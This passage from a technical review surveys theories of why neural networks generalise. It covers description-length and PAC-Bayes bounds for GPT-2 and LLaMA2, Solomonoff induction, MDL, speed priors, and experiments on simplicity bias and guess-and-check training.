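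*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) eased this trade-off by counting tokens instead of documents. It replaced Hoeffding's inequality with one for martingales, which requires only that each new deviation average zero given everything before it. The sample size n is then the number of tokens, 1.2 trillion in the largest dataset, so a description can be billions of bits long.

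This allowed them to prove bounds for LLaMA2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. The models had been trained in the ordinary way, and the only compression was rounding the finished weights to about two bits each. The table shows the bounds on how often a model's most probable token is wrong. The middle column is a rough estimate of the description cost, calculated by putting exactly two bits per parameter into the formula.

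| Model | Description cost (percentage points) | Bound on error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 6 | 47.50 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion parameters | 9 | 47.85 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters | 20 | 58.26 |

Random guessing would be wrong more than 99.99% of the time, so all three bounds are informative. Larger models fit the text better, but their longer descriptions weaken the bound by more than the better fit improves it, so the largest model has the worst guarantee.

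The bounds reflect more than word frequencies. Lotfi and colleagues compared GPT-2 with Markov chains, which predict from counts of what followed the last few tokens. When both used four previous tokens, the loss was guaranteed to be at most 7.9 bits for GPT-2 and 22.4 bits for the Markov chain. The Markov chain's bound was higher because its table of counts takes many bits to store. The best Markov chain, which used one previous token, had a bound of 10.5 bits.

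However, counting tokens changes what the guarantee covers. It bounds the average loss if someone drew a new next token for each context in the training text. It doesn't cover new contexts, which include most users' prompts and are where an explanation of generalisation matters most. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many continuations are usually possible, so a model can't do well on redrawn tokens just by remembering the original ones. They also estimated the loss on redrawn tokens for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. That is weak support, since almost any measure of quality improves with size within one family of models.

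### Ignoring weights that make no difference

Both papers on language models shorten the description by changing the network. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, look instead for parts of the trained network that need no description. They measure the complexity of a function f by how much prior probability lies near it,

ln[1 / π(functions within distance ε of f)],

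where π is the prior. A function with many near-equivalents has low complexity, even if describing it exactly would take many bits.

To estimate this for a fully connected network, they compare its weights W with other weights W′. The change in the output is exactly a sum with one term per layer. The term for layer l depends on

(W′ₗ − Wₗ) Fₗ₋₁,

where Fₗ₋₁ holds the activations that the trained network passes into that layer, with one column per example. If the activations never vary in some direction, and have no component along it, changing the weights in that direction makes no difference to the output on those examples. Let rₗ₋₁ be a smoothed count of the directions that the activations do use. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Li and Xu obtain

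gap ≤ √[(1/n) Σ (dₗ + dₗ₋₁) rₗ₋₁],

where the sum is over layers and dₗ is the width of layer l. The dₗ part pays for the weights along the used directions, and the dₗ₋₁ part pays for specifying which directions those are.

For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If its incoming activations use only ten directions, the layer adds just 2,000 × 10 = 20,000 to the sum. But with 50,000 examples, this layer alone still contributes √(20,000/50,000), or about 0.63, before any constants, so even strong compression doesn't guarantee a small bound.

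Li and Xu report that the number of used directions falls during training, and that their complexity measure decreases as networks grow. This matches practice better than a bound that loosens with size. The unconditional version of the theorem depends on activations over the whole source of data, which nobody can observe. A second version, which researchers can compute from the training examples, assumes that new inputs add little in directions those examples don't use. Nobody has yet proved when this assumption holds, so the measured values are not yet guarantees.

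They also point out that a complexity measure can't match the gap of every individual function, because a function may happen to have a gap of zero while its complexity is positive.

### Does description length track the gap?

A loose bound might still be useful if the quantity inside it is larger for networks that generalise worse. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, using a measure that doesn't require compressing the weights.

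Suppose Alice and Bob both have the training images and the same training program, but only Alice has the labels. She sends the first block of labels using a code that treats all classes as equally likely. Both then train a network on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, so a label takes fewer bits if the network gave it a higher probability. They continue until Bob has every label and can train the final network himself. The prequential code length is the total number of bits sent. The regret is that total minus the number of bits needed to encode the same labels using the final network's predictions.

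Suppose there are 1,000 labels in ten classes. The first 100 take 332 bits. If the next 400 take 2 bits each and the last 500 take 1.2 bits each, the total is 1,732 bits. A final network that fits all the labels almost perfectly might need only 10 bits for them, so the regret is 1,722 bits. Informally, Bob needed these extra bits to learn the network.

Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, varying depth, batch size, weight decay, dropout and random seed. The correlation between the regret and the generalisation gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification error. For an earlier estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training set, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.08. The regret correctly ordered roughly 84% of pairs of networks by classification gap. It also tracked the gap closely for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar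 dataset with 100 classes.

These correlations are strong, but it is unclear how much they explain. Each network is tested on a block of labels it has not yet seen, so the regret is the loss of earlier networks on new examples minus the loss of the final network on its training examples. The generalisation gap differs only in using the final network for the new examples too. Quantities this similar should correlate, whatever the reason for good generalisation.

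Yang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the average regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, measured by how often the training procedure would produce them as the labels vary. One condition compares the probability the network gives the training labels with the probability that those labels, among all possible ones, led to its weights. Nobody can check this condition directly for a real network.

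They then derive a bound on the error for a fixed test set, but it can't give an informative number, so the case for the measure depends on the correlations. In the theorem, m + n examples are split at random into m for training and n for testing, and the description includes the split. If there are S possible splits, a labelling with exactly n errors has all of them in the test set with probability 1/S. The theorem for deterministic training excludes only outcomes with probability below δ/(2S), which is less than 1/S, and the regret lowers this threshold further. However small the regret, the theorem therefore never excludes a network that gets every training example right and every test example wrong.

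### Whether a bound explains generalisation

Some researchers think that description-length and PAC-Bayes bounds already remove most of the mystery. In the 2023 paper, Lotfi, Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues argue that we should stop counting hypotheses and ask "which hypotheses are a priori likely". A learner can allow every function and still prefer some, so adding functions does no harm provided that those which fit the data keep a high prior probability. The ability to fit random labels is not a paradox either, because a learner that prefers simpler functions can choose one when it fits the data and still fit noise when none does.

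They also computed bounds for larger models. For versions of GPT-2 with 354 to 849 million parameters, the guaranteed loss was between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, slightly better than the 12.12 bits for the version with 124 million. The differences are small, and the bounds on the error rate showed no clear trend, but a bound based on counting the functions a network can represent would have become clearly worse as the models grew. They searched less thoroughly for good settings for the larger models, so the bounds for those models could probably be improved.

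This argument answers the classical worry by showing that a network can belong to an enormous class and still have a guarantee. Nothing in the proof is specific to neural networks. The argument explains less about training. If a network takes 8,000 bits to describe and gets 5% of its 50,000 training examples wrong, the bound puts its true error below 29%, whether the network came from SGD, an exhaustive search or a lucky guess. Since the proof works for any way of choosing the network, it can't explain why SGD finds one with a short description when the same architecture can also represent functions that fit equally well and predict badly.

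The experiments leave the same gap. Dziugaite and Roy found large regions of good weights around the SGD solutions, but left open whether SGD must lead to them. For GPT-2, the researchers imposed the compression themselves by restricting the weights, and the bound for the ordinary model was vacuous. They say it is not clear how larger models become more compressible. LLaMA2 did come from ordinary training, but even its smallest version takes about 14 billion bits to describe, which is short only compared with 1.2 trillion tokens.

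A short description is also useless unless the function fits the data, and no function with a short description fits random labels. The bounds therefore depend on real data having regularities that the chosen code can express briefly, and on training finding functions that use those regularities. The bounds show why these two facts would be enough for good prediction, but they don't explain either one.

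## What would an ideal learner be?

Description-length bounds hold for any code fixed in advance, and they give no reason to prefer one code to another. An ideal learner would need such a reason. The best-known proposal, Solomonoff induction, combines every method of prediction that a computer can run. It is a Bayesian mixture, and its main guarantee can be proved in two lines.

### Combining predictors

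Suppose data arrive one bit at a time, and a predictor assigns probabilities to 0 and 1 before each bit. The product of the probabilities it assigned to the bits that occurred is its probability for the whole sequence x, written ν(x). Its total loss is log₂[1/ν(x)] bits. A predictor that always assigns 1/2 to each option loses one bit per step, and one that always assigns probability 1 to the correct bit loses nothing.

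Now take a list of predictors ν₁, ν₂, … and give each a weight wᵢ, with a total of at most 1. The mixture gives the sequence the probability

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x).

To predict the next bit, it averages the members' predictions. After each bit, it multiplies every member's weight by the probability that member gave to the bit, then rescales the weights. This is Bayes' rule with the initial weights as the prior. Since no term in the sum is negative,

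ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ νᵢ(x),

and taking logarithms gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of member i + log₂(1/wᵢ).

The mixture's regret is its extra loss compared with a member. Sterkenburg emphasises that this limit on the regret is the same for every sequence, however long, and holds without any assumption about where the data come from.

For example, suppose each member predicts that a different block of ten bits will repeat forever. There are 1,024 possible blocks, so each member gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰. If the data repeat a block, the right member loses nothing. The mixture gives probability 1/2 to each of the first ten bits, because half of the members that still match the data predict a 0 and half predict a 1. It therefore loses ten bits in total, then predicts perfectly. If a member with weight 2⁻¹⁰ instead loses 500 bits on a noisy sequence, the mixture loses at most 510.

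Adding more members to the mixture can increase its loss only slightly. If we give half of the total weight to a predictor that always answers 1/2, each block is left with a weight of 2⁻¹¹. The mixture then loses at most 11 bits on repeating data and at most n + 1 bits on n bits with no pattern.

The same argument limits the number of mistakes. Suppose the mixture always guesses the bit to which it assigns the higher probability. When a guess is wrong, the mixture gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to its total loss. If a member with weight 2⁻¹⁰ predicts perfectly, the mixture therefore makes at most ten mistakes.

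If the data are random and one member gives their true probabilities, the mixture's predictions converge to that member's with probability 1. The expected extra loss at each step is never negative, and its sum over all steps is at most log₂(1/w), so it shrinks towards zero. This bound and a standard inequality imply that the expected sum of the squared errors in the mixture's probabilities is at most 0.35 log₂(1/w). For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, that sum is at most 3.5, so the mixture's probability is off by more than 0.1 in at most about 350 steps on average, though the theorem doesn't specify when those steps occur.

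### A prior over all programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed including every program in the mixture, and Leonid Levin later made the definition rigorous. It starts with a choice of universal programming language, meaning one that can run programs written in any other. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that a computer running this language produces output beginning with x when its program is a stream of random coin flips. The flips produce any particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs have more weight.

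For example, a million zeros would have probability 2^(−1,000,000) if coin flips determined the output directly. But if a 50-bit program prints zeros forever, M gives those million zeros a probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁰.

M is also a mixture of predictors, so the regret bound applies. Compared with any predictor that has a program of ℓ bits,

loss of M ≤ loss of the predictor + ℓ + c,

where the constant c depends only on the language. If the data come from a source whose probabilities a program can compute, the predictions of M converge to those probabilities, again with probability 1.

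This guarantee is strong for long sequences and weak for short ones. Over ten million bits of data, the ideal learner loses at most about 0.008 bits per step more than a predictor with a ten-kilobyte (80,000-bit) program. Over 10,000 bits, the guarantee is useless, because it still allows 80,000 bits of extra loss, while guessing loses only 10,000 bits in total.

### Choosing one hypothesis

A mixture keeps every hypothesis that still has some weight. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed, selects the hypothesis H that minimises

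L(H) + log₂[1/P(x | H)],

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state H. The other term is the number of bits needed to state the data with the help of H. For 1,000 bits of which 700 are ones, three hypotheses might compare as follows.

| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bit is 1 with probability 0.50 | 7 | 1,000 | 1,007 |
| Each bit is 1 with probability 0.70 | 7 | 881 | 888 |
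| The exact sequence, listed in full | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Seven bits are enough to state a probability to two decimal places. A hypothesis that lists the sequence fits the data perfectly but is as long as the data.

With weights wᵢ = 2^(−L(Hᵢ)), the mixture's probability is a sum that includes the term for the hypothesis MDL selects, so its total loss is never larger than the MDL total. MDL also can't spread its prediction over several hypotheses. In the example of repeating blocks, 128 blocks remain possible after three bits, all with descriptions of the same length. The mixture gives the next bit a probability of 1/2, while MDL selects one block and gives its next bit a probability of 1, although half of the remaining blocks have the opposite bit there. MDL is still closer to ordinary training, which also produces a single network.

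### Why no computer can run Solomonoff induction

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. Its loss is at least one bit per step on this sequence. But a program can produce the sequence by running the predictor, so another computable predictor gets every bit right, and the first predictor's regret relative to it grows without limit. Solomonoff's bound rules out such regret, so his predictor can't be computable.

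The obstacle is that some programs run for a long time without printing anything. To find M(x), one would have to know which of them will eventually print x. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight to its estimate once that program prints x. The estimate only rises and converges to M(x), but there is no general way to tell how close it is. As Ebtekar and colleagues mention, a halting machine with five internal states can run for at most 47,176,870 steps, while one with six states is known to run for a number of steps too large to write out in digits.

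Predictions are even harder to approximate than M itself. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. The estimates of M(x1) and M(x) both rise as the computation runs, so their ratio can move up and down before it settles. Sterkenburg points out that someone who has to predict must stop the computation. If a computable rule sets the stopping point, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

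### Versions with limited computing time

Levin search is a method for problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time. If a program of ℓ bits solves the problem in t steps, the search finishes within about 2^ℓ × t steps. Finding a 20-bit program that runs in 1,000 steps takes about a billion steps, and finding a 100-bit program that is just as fast takes about 10³³. The search keeps the generality of Solomonoff induction but is practical only for very short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation to M that divides time in the same way, and the time it needs also grows exponentially with program length.

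Speed priors, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, favour programs that are fast as well as short. In a simple version, a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to print the data has weight 2^(−ℓ)/t, so the total prediction loss on its sequence is at most ℓ + log₂ t bits. For a program of 100 bits that runs for a billion steps, this bound is about 130 bits. The prior is computable because very slow programs add almost nothing to the total weight, and the bound is still useful for patterns that are quick to compute.

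However, Putnam's construction shows that the speed prior's predictions take exponential time to compute. On his sequence, the speed prior loses at least n bits over n predictions, so ℓ + log₂ t must be at least n for any program that prints the sequence. Printing it therefore takes at least 2^(n−ℓ) steps, and almost all of those steps go into computing the speed prior's predictions.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply a time limit to MDL. They consider only programs that can compute probabilities for the data, and produce samples, within T steps. Let P* be the one that minimises

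length of P + expected value of log₂[1/P(X)],

where X is the random data. The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can use. The expected loss that remains is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to such a learner.

A time limit can drastically change how well an ideal learner predicts. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. Suppose it expands 256 bits into a million. Solomonoff induction loses at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator's program, because it in effect tries every seed. For learners limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy of such data is almost as large as the number of bits, and the epiplexity is close to a constant. An efficient learner would therefore lose nearly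 a million bits. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

A time limit can also make the best program longer. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games from only the rules, by playing against itself. A learner with unlimited time could work out the best moves from the rules with a short program, but AlphaZero's playing strength depends on a large network.

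Epiplexity keeps MDL's balance between a short program and a good fit, and avoids waiting for programs that never finish. But it is defined as an average over random data, so it loses the regret guarantee that held for every sequence. It limits how long P* may run, but not how long finding P* may take. Searching all programs isn't feasible, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, for example from the area between the loss curve and its final value. These estimates come from networks, so they aren't independent evidence that networks come close to the best program.

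### Do real data have short descriptions?

A regret bound guarantees good predictions only if some short program predicts the data well. Goldblum and colleagues test this condition by using trained networks to compress labels. Someone who has the inputs and the network can reconstruct the labels from Σ log₂[1/p(yᵢ | xᵢ)] bits, plus at most two, where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The full description of the labels also includes the compressed network and the program that decodes it.

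For example, if the network takes 8,000 bits and each label then takes half a bit on average, the 50,000 labels of CIFAR10 take 33,000 bits, including the network, instead of 166,000. On random labels, an 8,000-bit network will almost certainly improve on guessing by at most about 8,000/50,000 = 0.16 bits per label.

Goldblum and colleagues greatly compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tables of data they tried. At most one list of labels in 2^(k−1) can be shortened by k bits, so these labels almost certainly did not come from a uniform random draw. They also rearranged tables of data, such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, into images for convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs. The networks still predicted well, and description-length bounds accounted for most of their accuracy. They take this as support for their view that networks and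 real data tend towards the same kind of simplicity.

The compression shows that real labels are far from random, which is enough to reject the uniform average behind No Free Lunch. But it doesn't identify one correct measure of simplicity, because the networks and the decoding program already favour some patterns. Ebtekar and colleagues raise this problem when they ask, "low complexity relative to what, and why?"

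### The choice of language

Proponents of Solomonoff induction often answer that the programming language hardly matters. By the invariance theorem, if an interpreter for language U can be written in language V using c bits, then the shortest description of any data is at most c bits longer in V than in U. The same constant limits how much the total loss can increase.

A constant can still determine every prediction on a small dataset. In the modulo-19 problem, the line f₁ and the cubic f₂ both fit the three observations. Suppose that f₁ takes five bits in language U. Define a language V in which the one-bit program 0 produces f₂, and a 1 followed by any program of U runs that program. V is universal, and over a whole sequence its learner loses at most one bit more than U's. But f₁ takes six bits in V and f₂ takes only one. After the three observations, V's learner therefore assigns f₂ 32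 times the probability of f₁ and predicts that f(0) is 9. If f(0) turns out to be 0, the learner rules out f₂ and recovers. A language with a longer list of wrong values built in could delay the recovery for as long as we like.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much damage the choice of programming language can do. For a sequence without randomness, the number of errors the learner makes is at most about the length of the sequence's shortest program. If the language has no programs shorter than m bits, this bound guarantees nothing about the first m predictions.

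Their worst results concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a prior of this kind to choose actions. They construct a prior that gives high probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but never rewards it again once it departs from that policy. The agent then never departs from the policy unless it expects very little reward from following it, so it never finds out that departing would not end its rewards. A bad prior is less dangerous in prediction, because the learner sees the next bit whatever it predicted, and that bit can correct the prior.

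A natural choice of language would solve the problem, but nobody has found one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank languages by how easily they simulate one another, and proved that the stable ranking he was looking for doesn't exist. Requiring short interpreters to and from a standard language still leaves someone to choose the standard, and it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Leike and Hutter constructed a language that needs only seven extra bits to run ordinary programs, but whose prior keeps the agent on its policy until the reward it expects falls below 1% of the maximum.

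Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction supports any objective idea of simplicity. For any two fixed languages, the measures of complexity per bit agree more and more as a sequence grows, but for a fixed sequence, we can choose languages whose measures differ by any amount. Every prior can also count as a preference for simplicity, because some code gives short descriptions to whatever has high prior probability. And the proof of convergence requires only that every hypothesis has some positive weight, so it doesn't depend on favouring short programs.

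Sterkenburg also questions the value of Solomonoff induction as a target for machine learning. Any version a computer can run loses the guarantee for all computable sources, which was the reason for calling the original ideal. He cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth about how defenders answer two problems. They answer the problem of computability by pointing to approximations, and the problem of language by pointing to agreement in the limit. But two computable approximations need not agree even in the limit. For Sterkenburg, advice to approximate Solomonoff induction amounts to little more than advice to include many hypotheses. If networks favour outputs that a particular compression program can shorten, he considers that an interesting fact about their inductive bias, but calling it an approximation to a universal prior adds nothing. Researchers should ask which data the bias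 suits.

### Measuring length from what is already known

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that a universal prior can be arbitrary on any finite stretch of data. They give up absolute simplicity and instead measure a program's length relative to the information someone already has. The text of *Hamlet* takes many bits to write out, but someone with internet access can fetch it with a short command. They represent all the available information as a string q, which every program can read. If q contains an interpreter for another language, a program can use that language by specifying where the interpreter is in q.

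Write L(x | q) for the total loss on the data x of Solomonoff induction with access to q, and Lₚ(x) for the loss of a rival predictor with program p. The information that p adds about x is the loss that the ideal learner would save by reading p as well:

I(p : x | q) = L(x | q) − L(x | p, q).

Their Theorem 3 states that, for every p, q and x,

L(x | q) − Lₚ(x) ≤ I(p : x | q) − I(q : x | p) + c,

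where c depends only on the reference computer. The subtracted term is the help that q gives to someone who already has p. It can't be negative by more than a constant, so the regret is at most I(p : x | q) plus a constant.

The proof uses the fact that an ideal learner that can read p can also run it, so L(x | p) ≤ Lₚ(x) + c. The regret is therefore at most L(x | q) − L(x | p) + c. Adding and subtracting L(x | p, q) turns this bound into the difference between the two information terms, plus c.

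Suppose x records the winners of next season's 1,000 matches, and nothing known today predicts them better than a coin flip. The ideal learner has a loss of about 1,000 bits. A program that happens to contain 300 of the results and gives even odds on the others has a loss of 700 bits. The 300-bit difference is exactly the information the program adds.

The old bound depends on the length of the rival's program. If that program contains a billion random bits, such as a network's random starting weights, the old bound allows the rival to outperform the ideal learner by a billion bits. Theorem 3 doesn't allow this, because random bits normally carry almost no information about the data.

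Another theorem in the paper shows that if a program of r bits uses q and random numbers to write a predictor, that predictor adds on average at most r bits of information about the data x, plus a constant. The chance of exceeding this limit by k bits is at most about 2^(−k). An engineer with a short new idea therefore can't expect to beat the ideal learner by much, unless she obtains information that q lacks.

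This reply gives a good reason to use Solomonoff induction when computing time is unlimited. Any method we could build from what we know would do at most slightly better, so we don't have to show that the world is simple in some absolute sense. The reply also explains what is wrong with language V. Someone with no prior information about f₂ would have no reason to build it into a language, and according to Ebtekar and colleagues, picking out f₂ before the third observation requires information equivalent to the observations.

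Even with this reply, the constant c still depends on the choice of reference computer. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend a computer that makes the constants small and that everyone could agree on. This convention is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, and a badly chosen computer could still make the bound useless on a small dataset.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, which still depend on patterns in the data. In the football example, the ideal learner predicts no better than a coin flip.

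The guarantee also applies only to the logarithmic loss. If we count wrong guesses instead, there is an incomputable sequence on which the ideal learner gets every bit wrong. At least one of two simple strategies, always guessing 0 or always guessing 1, would be right at least half the time on that sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally.

For deep learning, the most serious limit is computing time. Consider a rival program that contains the 256-bit seed which the generator expands into a million bits. The seed adds only about 256 bits of information for the ideal learner, which could find it by trying every possibility, so Theorem 3 limits the regret to about that much. An efficient learner without the seed loses nearly a million bits more than the rival. The theorem's bound therefore fails for learners that anyone could run, and extending it to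 them would require a measure of information that accounts for computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues leave that to future work.

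## Do networks favour simple functions before training begins?

Solomonoff's prior gives each output the probability that a computer produces it when run on random coin flips. We can get a similar prior over functions from an untrained neural network by repeatedly drawing all its parameters at random and recording how often it computes each function.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the rule that takes each parameter setting to the function it produces, which they call the parameter-function map. Many settings give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their weights changes the parameters but not the outputs. The prior probability of a function is

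P(f) = probability that randomly drawn parameters produce f.

This is also the share of parameter space that f occupies, weighted by how often the random draw lands in each part.

### Why probable functions have short descriptions

Suppose someone knows the architecture and the distribution of the random parameters. With unlimited computing time, they could work out P(f) for every function and build a code that describes f in about log₂[1/P(f)] bits. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length of the shortest program for f, is therefore at most log₂[1/P(f)] + c, where c covers the instructions for building the code. Rearranging gives

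P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

The instructions are short compared with the description of a typical function, so c is relatively small. Because nobody can compute K(f), Valle Pérez and colleagues use an approximation K̃(f) and two constants, a and b, that depend on the map but not on f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

This simplicity-bias bound comes from earlier work by Dingle and colleagues, who had found that it described maps as different as RNA folding and option pricing.

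The bound implies that any very probable function must be simple, but not that such functions exist. A network that produced all functions equally often would also satisfy it, so experiments are needed to find out whether real networks are biased towards simple functions.

Valle Pérez and colleagues use the same seven-bit functions as Mingard and colleagues. To measure a function's complexity, they list its 128 outputs in a fixed order and apply a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, a method behind many file compressors. Roughly, the measure cuts the list into pieces, each of which copies an earlier stretch and adds one new bit, and multiplies the number of pieces by log₂ 128 = 7. The alternating list 0101… has three pieces and a complexity of 21, while a random list has about twenty pieces and a complexity of about 140.

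Sterkenburg's objection that every prior favours simplicity under some code is weaker here, because the Lempel-Ziv measure was not designed around networks. The probable functions could have been complex by this measure. Probability also correlated with other complexity measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function.

### Random networks with seven inputs

There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. It had two hidden layers of 40 units each, with the usual rule that replaces negative numbers by zero (ReLU). Valle Pérez and colleagues drew its parameters up to ten billion times and ranked the functions by how often they appeared. The probability of the function at rank r was close to

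1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r).

By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and the thousandth most common about 1 in 89,000. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly produce no repeats. The functions with high probability all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

Extending the formula to every function gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude. The sample can confirm only about ten of those orders, because rarer functions don't appear in it often enough for their probabilities to be estimated. The curve barely changed when the researchers drew the parameters from other distributions. They found a similar link between probability and simplicity in the labels that a four-layer convolutional network gave to 1,000 CIFAR10 images.

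### Weakening the preference

These results don't show that the preference for simple functions causes good generalisation, since some other property of the networks might be responsible. To test this, Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the preference. They used a network with ten layers of 40 units, replaced ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function, and drew the starting weights from a normal distribution of width σ. As σ grows, a tanh network enters a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs become large in later layers, and its preference for simple functions weakens.

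Mingard and colleagues trained networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8 to fit 64 of the 128 strings exactly. When the target function was simple, the σ = 8 networks made many more errors on the other 64 strings than the σ = 1 networks did. When the target was very complex, both did badly. The σ = 1 networks typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks typically learned functions more complex than the target.

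Even at σ = 8, the preference is enormous by ordinary standards. The researchers estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This isn't enough because complex functions are so numerous. About 2^K functions have complexity K, so if each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the probability of drawing any function of complexity K is

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

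When α = 1, the two factors cancel, so all levels of complexity are equally likely. When α = 0.9, a random network is about 4,000 times as likely to have complexity 140 as complexity 20. The measured distribution was nearly flat for σ = 1 and heavily skewed towards complex functions for σ = 8.

Training data then rule out functions that don't fit them. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m, so one that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. Mingard and colleagues estimated this probability from the most accurate functions they had at each complexity, then multiplied it by P(K). The result predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions SGD found, for both values of σ and several training set sizes.

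That check matters because larger starting weights also change how SGD behaves. The prediction uses only the prior and the data, so the change in the prior seems to account for most of the difference in this small system. Test error also rose with σ and the number of layers on MNIST and CIFAR10, but those problems were too large for the same calculation, so the effect of the prior is harder to separate from the effect on training.

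In another experiment, the researchers discarded every learned function whose complexity exceeded a cap. Raising the cap above the target function's complexity steadily increased the error of a learner that picks uniformly at random among functions that fit the training data. It made little difference to the error of the σ = 1 network, as Lotfi and colleagues' argument about preferences would suggest.

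Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks have a built-in Occam's razor, a preference for simple functions just strong enough to cancel the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. They consider this preference, together with structured data, a key to networks' success, but only a partial explanation. Their theory covers only classification, they could not make the preference much stronger, and they expect the features that SGD learns to matter on large datasets. The argument also assumes that SGD finds each function that fits the training data with a probability roughly proportional to its prior probability, which needs separate evidence.

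### Replacing gradient descent with guessing

If the prior explains most of generalisation, any method that fits the training data should generalise about as well as gradient descent. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this with guess and check, which redraws all the parameters at random until the network gets every training example right. On small training sets, guess and check and Pattern Search, another method that uses no gradients, both reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

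They explain this by the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that generalise badly. A setting picked at random from those that fit will therefore probably generalise well. On this view, the implicit bias of SGD is secondary.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) argue that the comparison was unfair to SGD. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew each starting weight between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check did not improve.

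Weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for this network, so its outputs are also large. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss is already tiny and SGD almost stops, leaving the boundary between the classes close to the images. The scale doesn't matter for guess and check, because doubling all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network without bias terms doubles every output and leaves the predicted class unchanged.

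Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the data, but further training improved nearly all of them, so good solutions made up only a small part of the volume of parameter space that fitted the data. Before that training, the networks still scored 83% on a task where guessing scores 50%. The prior was therefore enough for a fair amount of generalisation, and SGD reduced the error from about 17% to 4%.

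Chiang and colleagues also reported that wider networks improve guess and check, but Peleg and Hein found that width improved SGD and made almost no difference to guess and check. The results differ partly because Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar training loss after dividing the outputs by the size of the weights, which has a different effect at different widths. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how steeply the output changes with the input, the trend reversed. They therefore relied on average test accuracy, which doesn't need this correction. Greater depth made guess and check worse and either lowered SGD's accuracy or left it unchanged, though Peleg and Hein don't claim that this holds with more data.

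### The cost of guessing

A function chosen uniformly at random fits n binary labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Fitting 16 examples takes about 65,000 guesses on average, and fitting 32 takes about four billion. With ten classes, 30 examples would take 10³⁰ guesses. A network's bias towards simple functions can reduce these numbers, but they still grow exponentially with the number of examples, so Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images.

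The cost also tells us something about generalisation. Let P(U) be the probability that one random draw fits all m training examples, so that guess and check needs 1/P(U) draws on average. From PAC-Bayes theory, Valle Pérez and colleagues obtain

−ln(1 − error) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1),

where "error" is the average error of the random networks that fit. For two-way labels and a network with no useful preference, P(U) is about 2⁻ᵐ, and the bound is no better than chance. If random networks fit 1,000 examples with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound with δ = 0.05 guarantees an average error below 8%. But it would take about 10³⁰ guesses to find one such network and check. Guess and check can therefore generalise well on problems where nobody could ever run it.

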